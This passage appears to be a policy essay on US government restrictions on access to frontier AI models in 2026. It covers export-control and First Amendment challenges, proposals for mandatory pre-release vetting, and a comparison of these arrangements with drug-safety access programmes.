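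More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this helps the biggest companies, which can prepare for rules that their competitors have to guess. By contrast, Jazz's competitors knew what the sodium oxybate programme required. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

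The government's role now looks smaller than the July report suggested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply to the company's own verification programmes. Anthropic still reviews applicants for Specialized Access with the government, and may share its other lists with officials.

### Export law and the First Amendment

Lutnick based the June directive on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

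Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds both uses novel. A risk from particular countries is an odd basis for a rule that covers every foreigner in the world. Commerce had also said in three opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Anthropic's customers use its models remotely. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power. The Harvard Law Review adds that export rules exempt software that is already widely available, an exemption that might have covered Fable.

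Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the directive about a week later, which presumably left the court little to decide. Such cases are also hard to win, because Congress exempted these export decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff generally has to show instead that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

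The main constitutional objection is prior restraint, where the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint.

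The closest precedent for AI comes from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rule with help from EFF, a digital-rights group. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get a prompt court decision. EFF summarises the principle as "code is speech" and applies it to restrictions on AI models. However, the ruling is limited as a precedent because the court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

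Bernstein also wanted to publish his own code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells a service. Courts let the government regulate what a machine does, such as breaking into computers, more freely than the expression of ideas, and the government could argue that it was restricting only the former. That argument would be strongest for an order that covered only hacking, and weaker for one that also stopped people from using Fable to write essays. A developer of open-weight models would have a better First Amendment claim than Anthropic, because releasing weights looks much more like publishing.

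The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Anthropic may turn down customers by its own choice. But the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them, so it matters whether the framework is voluntary in practice. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request two weeks after Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, so OpenAI had reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

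### Arguments over mandatory vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should have to review the most powerful models before release, as it does with medicines. Companies can withdraw from a voluntary review, and the government can still intervene without warning, as it did in June. Sexton notes that the government treated GPT-5.5 differently from Fable 5, although he considers the two similar in ability. He wants the review process to cover every leading developer and give trusted defenders access first. He also wants reviewers to explain their decisions as far as possible and set a time limit on any decision to block a model.

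Either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, or private auditors licensed by the government could do this. Sexton would raise the Center's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million. He admits that the White House could interfere with the Center and that the auditors would depend on fees from the companies they audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create such auditors, the Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model, and a Commerce Secretary issued the June directive.

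The libertarian Cato Institute opposes this kind of vetting. It expects large companies to gain influence over the regulator and politicians to punish companies they dislike, which is especially worrying when the product helps people express themselves. Yet it considers the present arrangement in some ways worse than formal licensing by an agency like the FDA, which at least has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Cato and Third Way therefore both want Congress to pass a law that limits officials' discretion, but they disagree about whether any power to block a model can stay free of politics. Sexton's best reply is that the government has already used such a power, so refusing to legislate won't remove it.

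The Stimson Center objects that any restriction on access concentrates power, whether companies or officials manage it. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, and argues that money and attention should go to repairing software instead of guarding models. The administration has meanwhile proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its argument is strongest against permanent restrictions, because temporary ones can give defenders time to repair software.

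### Criteria, reasons, appeal and review

A drug programme puts limits on the people who control access as well as on the users. The AI arrangements have few of these protections.

| | Drug programme (REMS) | Anthropic's verification programmes | June export directive | Government's "trusted partner" framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Reasons | The FDA must explain publicly how the restrictions reduce the risk | No general legal duty to give any | A general reason, without details | Not public |
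| Appeal | The manufacturer can dispute the FDA's decision and go to court | A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days | A lawsuit on narrow grounds | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |
| Duty to review the restriction | At 18 months, three years and seven years | None in law | None, though Commerce withdrew it within weeks | None in the executive order |

The protections that apply to restricted drugs mostly help manufacturers. A patient whom a registry turns away usually has to rely on a doctor to take up the case. The doctor's help can matter a great deal, since the clozapine registry's staff reversed more than half of their refusals. A duty to review does not guarantee prompt action either, as the slow tightening of the fentanyl programme showed.

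Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test could help developers train their models to pass it, or show attackers what to try. But the government could keep the test classified and still publish who may apply, who decides and how long a decision takes. Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist at the Abundance Institute, makes this distinction in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, saying he sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

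Court review can force officials to produce their evidence. Earlier in 2026, in a dispute separate from the June directive, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record meant to justify its actions. The judge called that record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no comparable chance to examine the evidence in June, when officials described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

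Six technology companies signed a voluntary AI accord in September. On 3 December the White House said that they had since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and would aim to have independent board committees check compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These checks concern whether the models behave safely, so they give organisations no new way to object if Anthropic or the government leaves them off a list of approved users.
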